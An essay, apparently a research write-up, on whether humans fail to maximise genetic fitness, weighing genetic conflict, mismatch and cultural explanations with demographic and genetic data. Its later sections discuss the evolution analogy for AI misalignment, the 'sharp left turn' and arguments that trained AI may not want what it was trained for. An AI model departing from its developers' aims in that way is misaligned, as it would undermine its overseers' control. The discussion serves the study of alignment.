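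People's unwillingness to die in exchange for more descendants is strong evidence that they want other things for their own sake, but weaker evidence of how much those wants have reduced their number of descendants. Nobody has received such an offer from someone able to keep the promise, and a person willing to accept it would be easy to cheat. An instinct to refuse could therefore have increased fitness. Sperm donation is a more useful test because the offer is real and the donor survives, and most men still do not donate.

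Soares accepts that many people want children and love them deeply, but doubts that they care about their children's genomes. The earlier example of replacing a child's DNA also illustrates this point.

Tekofsky disputed the claim that humans don't optimize for genetic fitness, and said she knew people, mostly women, who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind. Some wait for a better partner even though this uses up fertile years, and others improve their health or finances first. Tekofsky thought such people were a small minority, but blamed this on how fast the environment has changed.

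Some people clearly do plan their lives around their children, but this is different from planning around genetic fitness. Thomas Kwa pointed out that the average woman who wants to raise excellent children does not also donate eggs or ask her male relatives to donate sperm, although this would do far more to spread her genes.

Rob Bensinger suggested another test. If poorer and less happy children went on to have more children themselves, a parent who was maximizing fitness would at least be tempted to raise their children to be poor and unhappy. Most parents would be horrified by the idea. The Uppsala study found a real trade-off of this kind, in which limiting family size improved the children's education and income but reduced the number of later descendants. Parents who learn this do not usually conclude that they should have had more children and spent less on their schooling.

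Tekofsky also argued that someone who knows the best action but is too afraid to take it could still count as an optimizer, because fear limits the available options. Tekofsky later attributed much of the disagreement to different definitions of "optimizer". The definition matters because if we treat fear as a limit on people's options, we could treat a dislike of pregnancy or a love of travel the same way, and then nobody would ever fall short. We can measure a shortfall only if people's options include things they are able to do but do not want to do.

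### Is selection strengthening the wish for children?

Before reliable contraception, a strong sex drive led to children whether or not people wanted them. Tekofsky argued that with birth control, people who want children now have more of them than people who only want sex, so genes that strengthen the wish for children should spread. Another commenter, tailcalled, agreed but added that even if such people become the majority in the future, that would not make present-day humans fitness maximizers.

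The reasoning is sound if the wish for children is partly genetic. The Chilean data can be used to estimate how fast selection could work. The women had an average of 2.67 children, with a standard deviation of 1.36. Large families contribute more members to the next generation, so the average child came from a family of about 3.36 children, 0.69 more than the average woman had. If a tenth of the differences in family size were due to inherited genes, selection would raise the average by about 0.07 children in a generation. Between 1990 and 2024, roughly one generation, average fertility worldwide fell by 1.1. Social and economic changes can therefore easily hide steady selection for larger families.

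The Uppsala data suggest that family size was only weakly inherited, at least at that time. After Goodman and colleagues adjusted for social background and other differences, people from families of seven or more had 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But most of these people had their children before the contraceptive pill was available, when the desire for children probably had less influence on family size. The researchers also had no genetic data, so they could not test whether particular genes were spreading.

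The desire to have children seems to be weakening in some places. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study found that American women in their late teens and twenties are "dramatically less likely to want children" than earlier generations were, according to NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026). Genes cannot change that quickly, so the causes must be mostly social. This does not contradict Tekofsky's argument, because selection depends on who has more children within a generation, not on whether that generation has fewer children than the last.

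Selection for the wish for children would favour anything that leads to larger families under present conditions, which might include a love of babies, early marriage or carelessness with contraception. It would not necessarily make people care about genetic fitness. A woman with a strong desire to raise children might have five, adopt a sixth and never think of donating an egg.

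## Whether genetic conflict can account for the shortfall

We can compare genetic conflict with small families by the share of lifetime reproduction a person loses to each. A woman who raises two children when she could have raised five loses 60%. If conflict ended one in every hundred of her pregnancies and she never replaced them, she would lose 1%. Americans lose about 70% if women in Niger show what is possible, or about 50% if the standard is women in Zimbabwe, who had about three surviving children.

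The estimates for mobile DNA and mitochondria measure lost reproduction, but transmission distortion measures how unevenly a parent passes on two versions of a gene. Suppose a father passes one version to 58% of his children, a bias that the sperm study would probably have detected. The other version loses 16% of its transmission, but, as explained earlier, he has as many children as before. Adding the 16% to lost births would treat one version's gain at the other's expense as a loss to the father. Distortion belongs in the comparison only if it also reduces the number of children.

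### Selfish centromeres and lost embryos

The largest loss attributed to human genetic conflict is the death of embryos. Hurst (2022), in *Selfish centromeres and the wastefulness of human reproduction*, notes that 30–60% of human embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes before they implant in the womb, and almost all of these embryos die before birth. Most of the errors come from the egg, as they affect 30–70% of eggs but only 1–4% of sperm.

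Hurst suggests that some centromeres cause these errors because they benefit from them. When an egg forms, a centromere that goes into one of the small cells that degenerate is lost. If it instead detaches and ends up in the egg with the competing centromere, the embryo has an extra chromosome and usually dies. That copy of the centromere would have been lost anyway, and if the embryo's death lets the mother conceive again sooner, an identical copy gets another chance to reach a child.

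The centromere gains more when the mother replaces more of the dead embryos. Suppose it kills every embryo that would not have inherited it, which is half of them. If she replaces none, she has half as many children as normal, and the number who inherit the centromere does not change. If she replaces half of the embryos that die, she has a third fewer children, but all of them carry the centromere, so a third more children inherit it than normally would. If she replaces nine in ten, she has only 9% fewer children.

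Some comparisons between species support Hurst's idea. In humans, cows, pigs and outbred mice, about 1% of embryos have an error in any given chromosome. The figure is about 0.04% in chickens and close to zero in zebrafish. Zebrafish release their eggs into the water, so an embryo's death frees no resources for its siblings. Inbred mice also have few errors, as Hurst would expect, because their paired centromeres are identical and neither can gain at the other's expense.

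But fruit flies make about as many of these errors as humans do, although they probably benefit much less from the early death of an embryo. Pairs of chromosomes that differ from each other may also simply be harder to divide correctly. Hurst calls the evidence suggestive rather than definitive. The review *Human embryo implantation* interprets the losses without invoking conflict among genes. It describes the womb as adapted to reject embryos with poor prospects, so that many embryos fail but most couples eventually succeed.

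Even if Hurst is right, humans lose far fewer births than embryos. *Early-acting inbreeding depression can evolve as an inbreeding avoidance mechanism* notes that humans can make up for dead embryos by trying again. A woman without contraception might give birth every 30 months and spend six of those months waiting for a conception that lasts. If selfish centromeres kill half of her embryos very early, she would wait about three months without those centromeres, so she has about 10% fewer births because of them. A woman who wants two children and starts at 25 would lose almost no births.

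### Comparing the size of the losses

The table puts these estimates beside the earlier ones. It counts mitochondrial harm as conflict, although most of it may be ordinary mutation.

| Cause | Share of lifetime reproduction lost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small families in the United States | 50–70% | High that it is over a third, low for the exact figure |
| New insertions of mobile DNA | 0.1–0.2%, or 2.3% if every insertion in a protein-coding gene is harmful | Medium for the lower range, low for 2.3% |
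| Mitochondrial variants that harm men | 0.01–0.02% for Leber variants, 0.25% in a hypothetical case | Medium for Leber variants, low for the rest |
| Distorters that change traits | About 1%, or 12.5% if suppressors seldom arise | Low, because both figures come from a model |
| Selfish centromeres | 0–10% | Low, because nobody has shown that they kill human embryos |
| Prader–Willi and Angelman syndromes | Up to 0.02% | High |
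| Normal effects of imprinted genes | Unknown | No estimate |

If all the highest figures for genetic conflict were correct, conflict would reduce people's reproduction by about 23% in total. Without that loss, the American average would rise from 1.6 children to about 2.1. The real increase would be smaller, because couples who stop at two children would still do so.

The comparison with Niger makes conflict an even weaker explanation. Women there also have mobile DNA, mitochondria and centromeres, yet they raise at least 5.7 children despite any harm these cause. Conflict can therefore explain the gap between 5.7 and 1.6 only if it does much more harm in rich countries.

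The last row is the main gap in this argument. Most of the other entries concern the chance of conceiving in a given menstrual cycle, which *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* calls fecundity. Fertility, the number of children born, also depends on what people want. If imprinted genes changed what people want, the table would not show the effect.

### Which genes gain from childlessness

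Conflict among genes can lead selection to favour childlessness only if some group of genes leaves more copies when its carrier has no children. The earlier table of forgone children shows no such group when the carrier's relatives do not benefit.

Menopause comes closest to being an exception. *Ecology drives intragenomic conflict over menopause* (Úbeda, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2013) models a woman who can either have another child or help raise other children in her group. Suppose that forgoing another child would let her help five more of the others survive. Leaving aside competition between relatives, an autosomal gene of hers then gains if its relatedness to those children is above one-tenth, which is one-fifth of its relatedness to her own child. Its relatedness to them is more likely to exceed one-tenth as she ages and more of her descendants live around her.

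If women usually leave their birth group and men usually stay, women are on average more closely related to their neighbours through their fathers than through their mothers. The genes a woman inherits from her father then start to benefit from infertility some years before the genes she inherits from her mother. Úbeda and colleagues suggest that conflict during those years causes the erratic hormone levels that many women have for a decade or more before menopause.

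So in this model, genes can gain when a woman stops having children, but only because other children survive. The model concerns when a long reproductive life should end, so it does little to explain why a woman of 30 who lives far from her relatives has no children. Menopause before 40 is also rare, affecting between 0.14% and 1.4% of women in the American ethnic groups that Úbeda and colleagues compare.

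Conflict among genes can also cause childlessness as a side effect that benefits no gene, for example by damaging sperm, but this does not explain why people choose to have few children.

### How quickly family size fell

Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a historical fall from more than four children per woman to about two. The Uppsala records show part of such a fall within a single generation. Goodman and colleagues report that the parents of the people in the sample had an average of 3.2 children, while the people in the sample who had children averaged 2.3. The real drop was probably smaller, because larger families were more likely to have a child born at the hospital during the 15 years of the study. Still, the people in the sample inherited their genes from those parents.

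Genes that lead to small families cannot easily spread this fast, because their carriers leave fewer children. In *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (2015), Tropf, Stulp and colleagues tested the direction of selection with DNA from British and Dutch women born in the twentieth century. Common genetic variants explained about 10% of the differences in how many children the women had and 15% in their age at first birth. The 10% estimate is uncertain (its standard error is 5 percentage points), but it is close to the genetic share of about 15% that *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* quotes from a study of birth intervals.

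Variants linked to an earlier first birth were also linked to more children, so selection should have been making women have their first child younger. Applying the standard formula for selection on related traits to the figures from Tropf and colleagues gives a decrease of a little over two months per generation. Instead, the average age at first birth has risen by four to five years in nearly all European countries and the United States since the 1970s. Tropf and colleagues call this an "evolutionary override" by the environment.

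Selection for larger families may eventually reverse part of the decline in fertility. *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* models a sudden drop in fertility caused by a change in the environment. In the model, genetic change works against the drop, and the birth rate slowly recovers.

Migration could provide a similar test. Moving from Niger to Sweden does not change a woman's genes, so if her daughters have families of the usual Swedish size, the cause must be something about where they grew up.

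These comparisons rule out a sudden change in genes as the main cause of the decline, but not an old genetic conflict that had little effect on family size until the environment changed.

### Maternal and paternal lines

If imprinted genes shaped family size, a variant's effect should depend on which parent it came from. In the UK Biobank, Hofmeister and colleagues found variants that had opposite effects depending on the parent, but these effects all involved growth or metabolism, partly because the researchers chose many such traits to study. For most traits, maternally and paternally inherited variants explained similar shares of the differences between people.

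Comparing half-siblings would be a simpler test than a genetic scan of family size. If the genes that affect family size are active only when they come from the father, half-siblings who share a father should resemble each other in family size more than those who share a mother. Researchers would have to allow for upbringing, since half-siblings with the same mother more often grow up together.

Contraception, education and women's employment are known to affect family size, and none of them obviously affects maternal genes differently from paternal ones. *Population decline* describes one couple whose genes would allow a large family but who choose to have no children, and another couple who need fertility treatment and have three. In these examples, the number of children depends more on the couples' choices than on their genes.

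### A patchwork of drives

Genetic conflict might still help to explain small families by affecting how human motives evolved. Suppose an ancestor had been born with a general desire to spread their genes. To act on it, they would have needed to decide how much weight to give each relative's children. For a man's half-siblings on his mother's side, the right weight is 0.5 for his maternal genes but zero for his paternal genes. If the desire were based on the maternal weights, selection on his paternal genes would have favoured mutations that weakened it.

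Hunger, lust and tenderness towards babies cause genetic conflict less often, because most genes in a body gain from eating, mating and keeping one's own children alive. Selection may therefore have produced separate drives like these rather than a general desire for genetic fitness. The drives worked well while sex led to children. Once contraception separated the two, people lacked the general desire that would have made them object to contraception.

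This version of the argument avoids some of the earlier problems because it does not require any gene to benefit from childlessness, and it allows an ancient conflict to have a new effect when the environment changes. But it explains less than it seems to, because genes conflict mainly over how relatives are treated. All of a woman's genes and nearly all of a man's benefit when their carrier has another surviving child at no cost to relatives. Without settling how much half-siblings matter, selection could have produced a strong desire for as many surviving children as possible, which would make men eager to donate sperm.

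The conflict among genes over relatives may not have been a serious obstacle either. Gardner and Ubeda note that ordinary autosomal genes make up most of the genome. These genes all give relatives the same weights, so selection on most of the genome would have favored a desire that used those weights.

A patchwork could also have evolved without conflict. In the comments on Soares's post, TekhneMakre suggests, much as Cannell did, that selection favours brains that produce useful behaviour with as little thinking as possible. Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* instead explains the patchwork by changes over time in the traits selection favoured. Martin Randall, also commenting on Soares's post, complains that a theory of many small inherited drives "is really flexible and can predict anything". Adding conflict to the theory does not fix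 this unless it leads to new predictions.

When parents stay together for life and both sexes are equally likely to leave home, there is little conflict between maternal and paternal genes. If such conflict prevented general fitness-seeking, animals that live this way should pursue reproduction more flexibly than closely related species whose parents change partners. In humans, we might also expect to find imprinted genes that affect how people weigh their own children against their relatives' children. No evidence of either has been found. The known effects of imprinted genes on growth, feeding and sleep show that conflict can shape particular traits, but not that it prevents general fitness-seeking.

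Hurst notes that chromosome errors in eggs increase much faster after about age 35. A woman who starts having children at 38 has far fewer years to replace lost embryos than one who starts at 22, and she may run out of time. If selfish centromeres cause many of these errors, later motherhood has made an old genetic conflict more harmful. This could explain some unwanted childlessness, but not why women now start later.

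### Explanations without conflict

The most common alternative is mismatch, the idea that motives which once led to large families no longer do so in modern conditions. Contraception, the standard example, cannot be the whole explanation, because most people in the Uppsala sample had their children before the pill was available, and they already had smaller families than their parents. Sotala also considers it misleading to say that sex reliably led to children before contraception.

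Status may be part of the mismatch. Liu and Lummaa trace biologists' interest in falling fertility to Daniel Vining, who pointed out in 1986 that high-status families in modern societies were not using their greater resources to have more children. Kaplan's theory, described earlier, attributes this to an old tendency to invest in status, which no longer leads to more descendants. In the comments on Soares's post, cubefox suggests that the career setbacks women face from having children matter more, and infers that women's innate desire for children must be fairly weak if a career can so easily outweigh it.

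Some supporters of mismatch add that natural selection has mattered less since agriculture began, because culture changes much faster than genes. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* disputes this. The British and Dutch data suggest that both sides are partly right, because selection was still acting on age at first birth, but social change moved that age much further in the opposite direction.

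Through cultural transmission, an idea can spread to people outside the family, whereas a gene for having no children disappears with its carriers. Suppose people who prefer small families have half as many children as others, but each persuades two more people during their lifetime. The preference will spread even though it leaves everyone who holds it with fewer descendants.

One commenter on Soares's post, averros, goes further and argues that human behaviour makes much more sense if fitness includes the spread of ideas. That may be a good way to study culture, but the question here is about genetic fitness. A childless teacher with a thousand devoted students has spread many ideas and still has a large shortfall in genetic fitness.

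In the same discussion, Quintin Pope argues instead that evolution could not put values directly into human minds. It could only shape how people learn and what they find rewarding, and people then formed their values during their lifetimes. People in the distant past had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour brains that learned to value it. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of its body at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. The effects of a choice on genetic fitness also appear too slowly for people to learn much from them.

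Pope thinks this fully explains why people do not pursue genetic fitness, and concludes that we can learn very little about AI from evolution, since training adjusts an AI's values more directly. James Payor disagrees on both points. He says that AI training also works without regard to how it gets its results, and that ancestral people did have a sense of something like the "multitude of my descendants" or the power of their family. He says he values some of these himself. Pope replies that such ideas are related to genetic fitness but not the same as it, and that people are indeed more likely to value them.

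Pope's argument explains well why parents don't care about their children's genomes, but Payor's reply shows that it leaves much of the shortfall unexplained. People could count their children and grandchildren long before anyone knew about genes. If they had evolved a strong desire for as many descendants as possible, they would come much closer to maximizing genetic fitness than they do. Perhaps selection did little to strengthen that desire because sex and love of children already led to large families. That would combine Pope's explanation with mismatch.

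None of these explanations requires conflict among genes. Even in a species of clones, where the same outcomes would benefit every gene, individuals could lack a concept of genetic fitness, struggle in a new environment or copy their neighbours' preference for small families. Evidence against genetic conflict therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, and several could be right at once.

Migrant families could help to separate two of these explanations. If family size depends on jobs, housing and contraception, the daughters of migrants from countries with large families should have about as many children as other women with similar incomes and education. If the daughters learn from their parents how many children to want, they should have somewhat more, especially if they grow up among other families from the same country.

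## Whether fitness is a definite enough objective to have been missed

Conflict among genes is one reason to doubt that humans had a single objective to miss. Another is that "fitness" has several definitions. People who choose small families have low fitness by some definitions and high fitness by others, so we need to know which definition matches how selection works before we call their behaviour a failure.

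### Three ways to keep score

The narrowest candidate is the relative frequency of a gene variant, meaning its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. These shares always add up to 100%, so they cannot all fall at once. If women in a country average 1.6 children whichever variants they carry, the population shrinks, but no variant loses share. One person can still do badly relative to others. In that country, a woman with one child would pass on each of her autosomal gene copies 0.5 times on average, compared with 0.8 times for the average woman. With five children, she would pass on each copy 2.5 times on average.

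An individual's inclusive fitness also counts the help a person gives to relatives. Americans fall roughly 50–70% short by this measure, based on the earlier comparisons with Zimbabwe and Niger. The broadest candidate is the species' total population, and humans look very successful by that measure because there are more than eight billion of them.

| What is counted | How people in low-fertility countries do | What conflict among genes changes |
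|---|---|---|
| A gene variant's share of the population | Most people pass on fewer copies than they could | Each gene has its own score, but none gains from a child forgone if no relative benefits |
| An individual's inclusive fitness | Well below what they could achieve | How many extra nieces and nephews make up for a lost child |
| The number of people | Very well so far, as part of a huge species | Nothing, unless a selfish genetic element shrinks the whole population |

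*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness and one named after the geneticist J. M. Thoday, which concerns the chance of having descendants after a very long time. Nobody knows yet how modern humans will do by Thoday's definition. The paper argues that all four can be understood as measures of how intense selection is, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

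### The case that humans succeeded

Jacob Cannell defends the broadest count in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead of its alignment with human aims. Cannell thinks that only the score matters, and that Soares is criticizing one detail of evolution's design, that people do not consciously pursue fitness. Cannell gives humans a score of more than 10,000, where a typical great ape species scores 1. With eight billion people, that implies fewer than 800,000 animals in a typical ape species.

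For Cannell, failure would have meant a species becoming "too intelligent to reproduce" and dying out. If that were common, archaeologists should have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by ancestors of elephants. The absence of such ruins is only weak evidence that these extinctions are uncommon, because there would also be no ruins if intelligent species seldom evolve. Cannell acknowledges a further problem, that people could not be here to discuss the question if their own ancestors had died out this way.

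Cannell also considers the exact definition of evolution's objective irrelevant, because humans do well by any reasonable one. This holds for Cannell's narrower comparison with other apes, which humans beat on all the measures below, but some other species beat humans on some of them. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) that the most numerous species is probably an ocean bacterium, *Pelagibacter communis*, with about 10²⁸ individuals. Trees have the most mass, and algae and grasses take in most of the energy. A commenter suggested counting all the energy a species controls, including power stations and fuel, which would put humans first.

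The larger problem is that the number of humans alive hardly responds to how many children people now choose to have. If the whole world had American fertility from now on, each generation would be about 1.6/2.1 = 76% as large as the one before, and there would still be about 500 million people after ten generations. That is more than 600 times the population of a typical ape species, so by this measure humans would still be a great success after some 300 years of small families. Today's population of eight billion reflects earlier births and falling death rates much more than current choices.

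### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

The first reply to Cannell's post was that selection promotes genes that increase their relative frequency, whatever happens to the total number of copies. People fail by that standard, and often know it, because they leave fewer copies of their genes than they could. TekhneMakre gave an example in which relative frequency and total number conflict. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes everyone reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects.

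For example, suppose a species has 1,000 members, each with one parent and an average of one surviving offspring. Carriers of A have 2% more offspring than non-carriers, and each copy of A lowers everyone's reproduction by 0.01%. Each copy therefore gives its carrier about 0.02 more offspring but reduces the population's total by about 0.1. If ten individuals carry A at the start, the results are as follows.

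| Generations | Share with A | Copies of A | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| About 230 | 50% | 165 | 330 |
| About 460 | 99% | 196 | just under 200 |

Gene A takes over while the species loses four-fifths of its members. The decline stops there only because fewer copies of A do less harm. Gene B would help everyone, but it would gradually disappear even if all 1,000 individuals carried it, because each carrier would have 0.98 × 1.1 = 1.078 offspring, while a mutant without B would have 1.1.

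TekhneMakre added that the example depends on the environment supporting only a fixed number of individuals, and that selection comes closer to increasing the total number of gene copies while a species has room to grow. This seems to concede too much, since the calculation above doesn't fix the population size and A still spreads. Growth does make the two counts agree more often, because carriers of a gene can have more offspring without taking anything from other individuals.

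*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* suggests that selection for a share of the species's descendants, rather than their total number, happens only in species that reproduce sexually. But every individual in the calculation has a single parent, so the result doesn't depend on sex. A commenter on tailcalled's post gave a more natural example. The first shark that ate its siblings in the womb probably had more offspring as a result, although the habit may have reduced the total number of sharks.

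Cannell replied that if A did too much damage, selection on larger groups would favour protection against it. As evidence, Cannell cited the defences that organisms have against mobile DNA and retroviruses. These defences are poor evidence for selection on groups, since the models of suppression showed that a gene that blocks a selfish element can spread within a single population because its carriers have more offspring.

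Selection between groups can work against A, but it has to be strong. Suppose a second island has 1,000 individuals and no A. After 460 generations, A has risen from 0.5% to 16% of the combined population, even though its own island is nearly empty. Selection between the islands would remove A only if the population of A's island died out or individuals from the other island replaced that population. In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, Bourrat argues that selection of groups is not a separate process, because it is a by-product of selection of individuals when biologists measure the fitness of individuals and groups in the same environment over the same period.

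Another commenter defended Cannell by noting that some species have always left more descendant species than others, so Cannell did not invent this kind of success to flatter humans. TekhneMakre accepted that selection between species exists but thought it has little effect compared with selection within species. TekhneMakre also objected that if we see an extreme outcome and then call it the aim, no search could ever count as having missed its aim.

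Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* argues that humans are well aligned with natural selection. A reply argues that if we define selection's aim so broadly that humans satisfy it, their success suggests that AI will be good at surviving, not that it will do what its developers wanted.

### The gene-drive objection

One commenter on Cannell's post objected that if relative frequency is the standard, a gene drive would get the highest possible score. A gene drive is a selfish genetic element that spreads by biasing its own inheritance. If one reached every individual but reduced the population from a million to ten, its share would be 100%, although only 20 copies of it would exist, compared with two million copies of the ordinary gene before. If the species died out, the share would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

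The replies accepted that a successful gene drive has very high gene-level fitness. Avoiding extinction is not a goal of evolution, and other genes can raise their own fitness by stopping the drive. The replies seem right. The objection shows that relative frequency is a poor measure of how well a species is doing, but the measure was proposed to describe which genes spread.

The exchange does involve conflict among genes, because a spreading gene drive gains while other genes in the same body lose. Relative frequency is therefore a separate score for each gene, and what raises one gene's score may lower another's.

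Genes in conflict can still both lose from childlessness. When a carrier stays childless through contraception and no relative benefits, the drive gene and the genes that would suppress it both leave fewer copies.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala's objection is about change over time. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them. Sotala imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour when 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light version. All 36 light moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 light copies leave 5,400 copies, or 45 each, and the 80 dark copies leave 2,600, or 32.5 each.

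Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions, but the breeder wanted light moths, not moths with high fitness. If the breeder had preferred dark moths and reversed the proportions, the fitnesses would have been 30 for the light version and 42.5 for the dark one.

Natural conditions can reverse in the same way, sometimes because of the trait itself. Sotala describes bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. They kill their competitors and take over, after which the toxin is useless because every survivor is immune. Bacteria that stop making the toxin save energy and spread, and then those that stop making the antidote do too. This leaves the population vulnerable, so making the toxin becomes an advantage again. Selection has favoured first making the toxin and then not making it, so no single trait was the target throughout.

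Selection can even lower average fitness. In another of Sotala's examples, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did. The trunk corresponds to TekhneMakre's gene A.

In the comments, leogao argued that there is still a stable objective. Moth populations turn darker when dark moths survive and reproduce better, and lighter when light ones do, so survival and reproduction describe the objective better than any colour does. A breeder selects moths to reach a colour chosen in advance, whereas in the wild the colour results from the conditions. leogao compared this to training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A tactic may win games early in training and stop working once opponents learn to defend against it, but the objective is to win throughout.

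Sotala replied that the bacteria are more like a version of AlphaGo that gets rewards for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. That comparison seems mistaken, because the measure of success was the number of descendants throughout. Making the toxin at first left a bacterium with more descendants than its rivals, and so did dropping the toxin once it was useless. The same measure can also favor opposite traits in a single animal, as with mountain hares, which are brown in summer and white in winter.

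Sotala's objection is independent of conflict among genes, so it would still apply if every selfish genetic element were suppressed. In a species of clones, every gene would gain from the same outcome, but the colour that best hid the animals could still change from one century to the next. Conflict could also persist in a perfectly stable environment, because maternally and paternally inherited genes could favour different treatment of half-siblings.

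### When all the scores fall together

Even if many acts help some of a person's genes and harm others, a particular act can still help or harm them all. In the earlier example of a woman who forgoes a child and helps her sister to have more, whether her choice succeeds can depend on which of her genes we consider. But if the sister has no extra children, the choice fails for all of them.

The broader definitions give the same result. The woman's inclusive fitness falls, and the species has one fewer member unless another couple's child replaces the missing one. Help to relatives cannot explain a low average number of children, so the situation in which the genes disagree is not typical of people in rich countries.

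Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a different ambiguity in a comment on Cannell's post. The history of life is equally consistent with a process that scores genes by their copies in DNA molecules, one that also counts copies in accurate computer simulations, and one that counts copies in anything that works like DNA. These ways of counting would give different results if people uploaded their minds to computers. They could also give different results for Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary treatment that replaces a child's DNA, if the new machinery carried the same information and passed it on. They all give the same result for a man who has a vasectomy today.

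So fitness is definite enough for people to fall short of it, but that does not mean selection was training human minds to want it. Oaks have fitness too, and nobody thinks selection was training them to want it. Selection can train minds to want something only if individuals inherit differences in how much they want it and those who want it more leave more copies of their genes. Ancestral people had no concept of genetic fitness, as Pope argued, so they could differ in how much they wanted children but not in how much they wanted fitness.

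Sotala thinks selection did favour wanting children, wanting sex, wanting to protect children and many other desires, which people weigh according to their circumstances. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. Sotala quotes an anthropology textbook reporting that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork. On this view, people today still have the motives that selection gave them but weigh them differently.

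These cases do not show that small families today are just as good for fitness. A forager who has to carry her children through the forest might raise more of them by not keeping two infants at once. The Swedish parents in the Uppsala study had no such constraint, and those with fewer children had fewer descendants. leogao agreed that people still have their old drives but thought that these now lead to far fewer children. He guessed that even foragers have enough children to replace themselves.

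Sotala then separated two versions of the evolution analogy. In the weak version, a motive that evolved because of its effects will continue after those effects have changed, so an AI's trained behaviour may also stop serving its original purpose in new conditions. Sotala accepts this version. In the strong version, humans now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured, and we should expect an AI to depart from its training just as sharply. Only the strong version requires selection to have had one coherent aim, because the weak version needs only a motive whose effects have changed, such as the sex drive, which used to lead to more children than it does now.

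Byrnes defends a claim between these two, that a learning process that rewards some outcome need not produce a mind that wants that outcome, even if the mind understands both the outcome and how the process created it. Byrnes thinks humans are the only example so far of a mind that has this understanding and still doesn't want the outcome. The claim does not require humans to be the winners of evolution, and it holds for every definition of fitness discussed here, since few people try to maximize the frequency of their genes, their inclusive fitness or the number of humans.

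Soares mentions that human motives might be defended on the grounds that no small psychological change would greatly increase a person's inclusive fitness, because selection would already have made it. That is plausible for past environments, but today a strong urge to donate sperm would greatly increase a man's fitness.

### The analogy since 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evolution as an analogy to argue that AI developers do not get what they train for. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the analogy as a warning against assuming that selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI. Soares used the analogy the same way on the podcast Clearer Thinking, when the host asked why people should not be hopeful given how helpful ChatGPT and Claude are.

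Critics have mostly attacked the inference from evolution to AI. In a short review of the book, listed among other critiques in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that evolution was not trying in any meaningful sense to produce beings that would maximize fitness in new environments, whereas AI developers do want their systems to behave well in new situations. Developers can also test an AI in many environments, shape it in finer detail and partly examine how it works. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not convincingly explaining why, if greater intelligence is so dangerous to weaker species, humans keep monkeys around.

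MacAskill's first point is the most relevant to whether fitness was a real objective, but it concerns what evolution was trying to do. None of the arguments described here, including his, involves conflict among genes.

The same is true of the argument over the sharp left turn. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) rejects the inference from the sudden growth of human abilities to a similar jump in AI. According to *A lens on the sharp left turn*, which summarizes the debate, Pope's reason is that each human generation had to start learning almost from nothing, while AI training is more like one continuous lifetime. Cultural transmission therefore let humans keep a great deal of learning that had previously been lost between generations, and AI has no comparable loss to recover.

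Byrnes reviewed the debate in January 2025 and proposed replacing evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. This brings the analogy closer to AI development, but it also assumes that the objective is definite, because a single designer can have a single aim. To include conflict among genes, we could replace Ev with a committee whose members disagree about how much people should do for their half-siblings. If the committee returned and found people using contraception without any benefit to their relatives, the contraception would not have given any member more of what they wanted.
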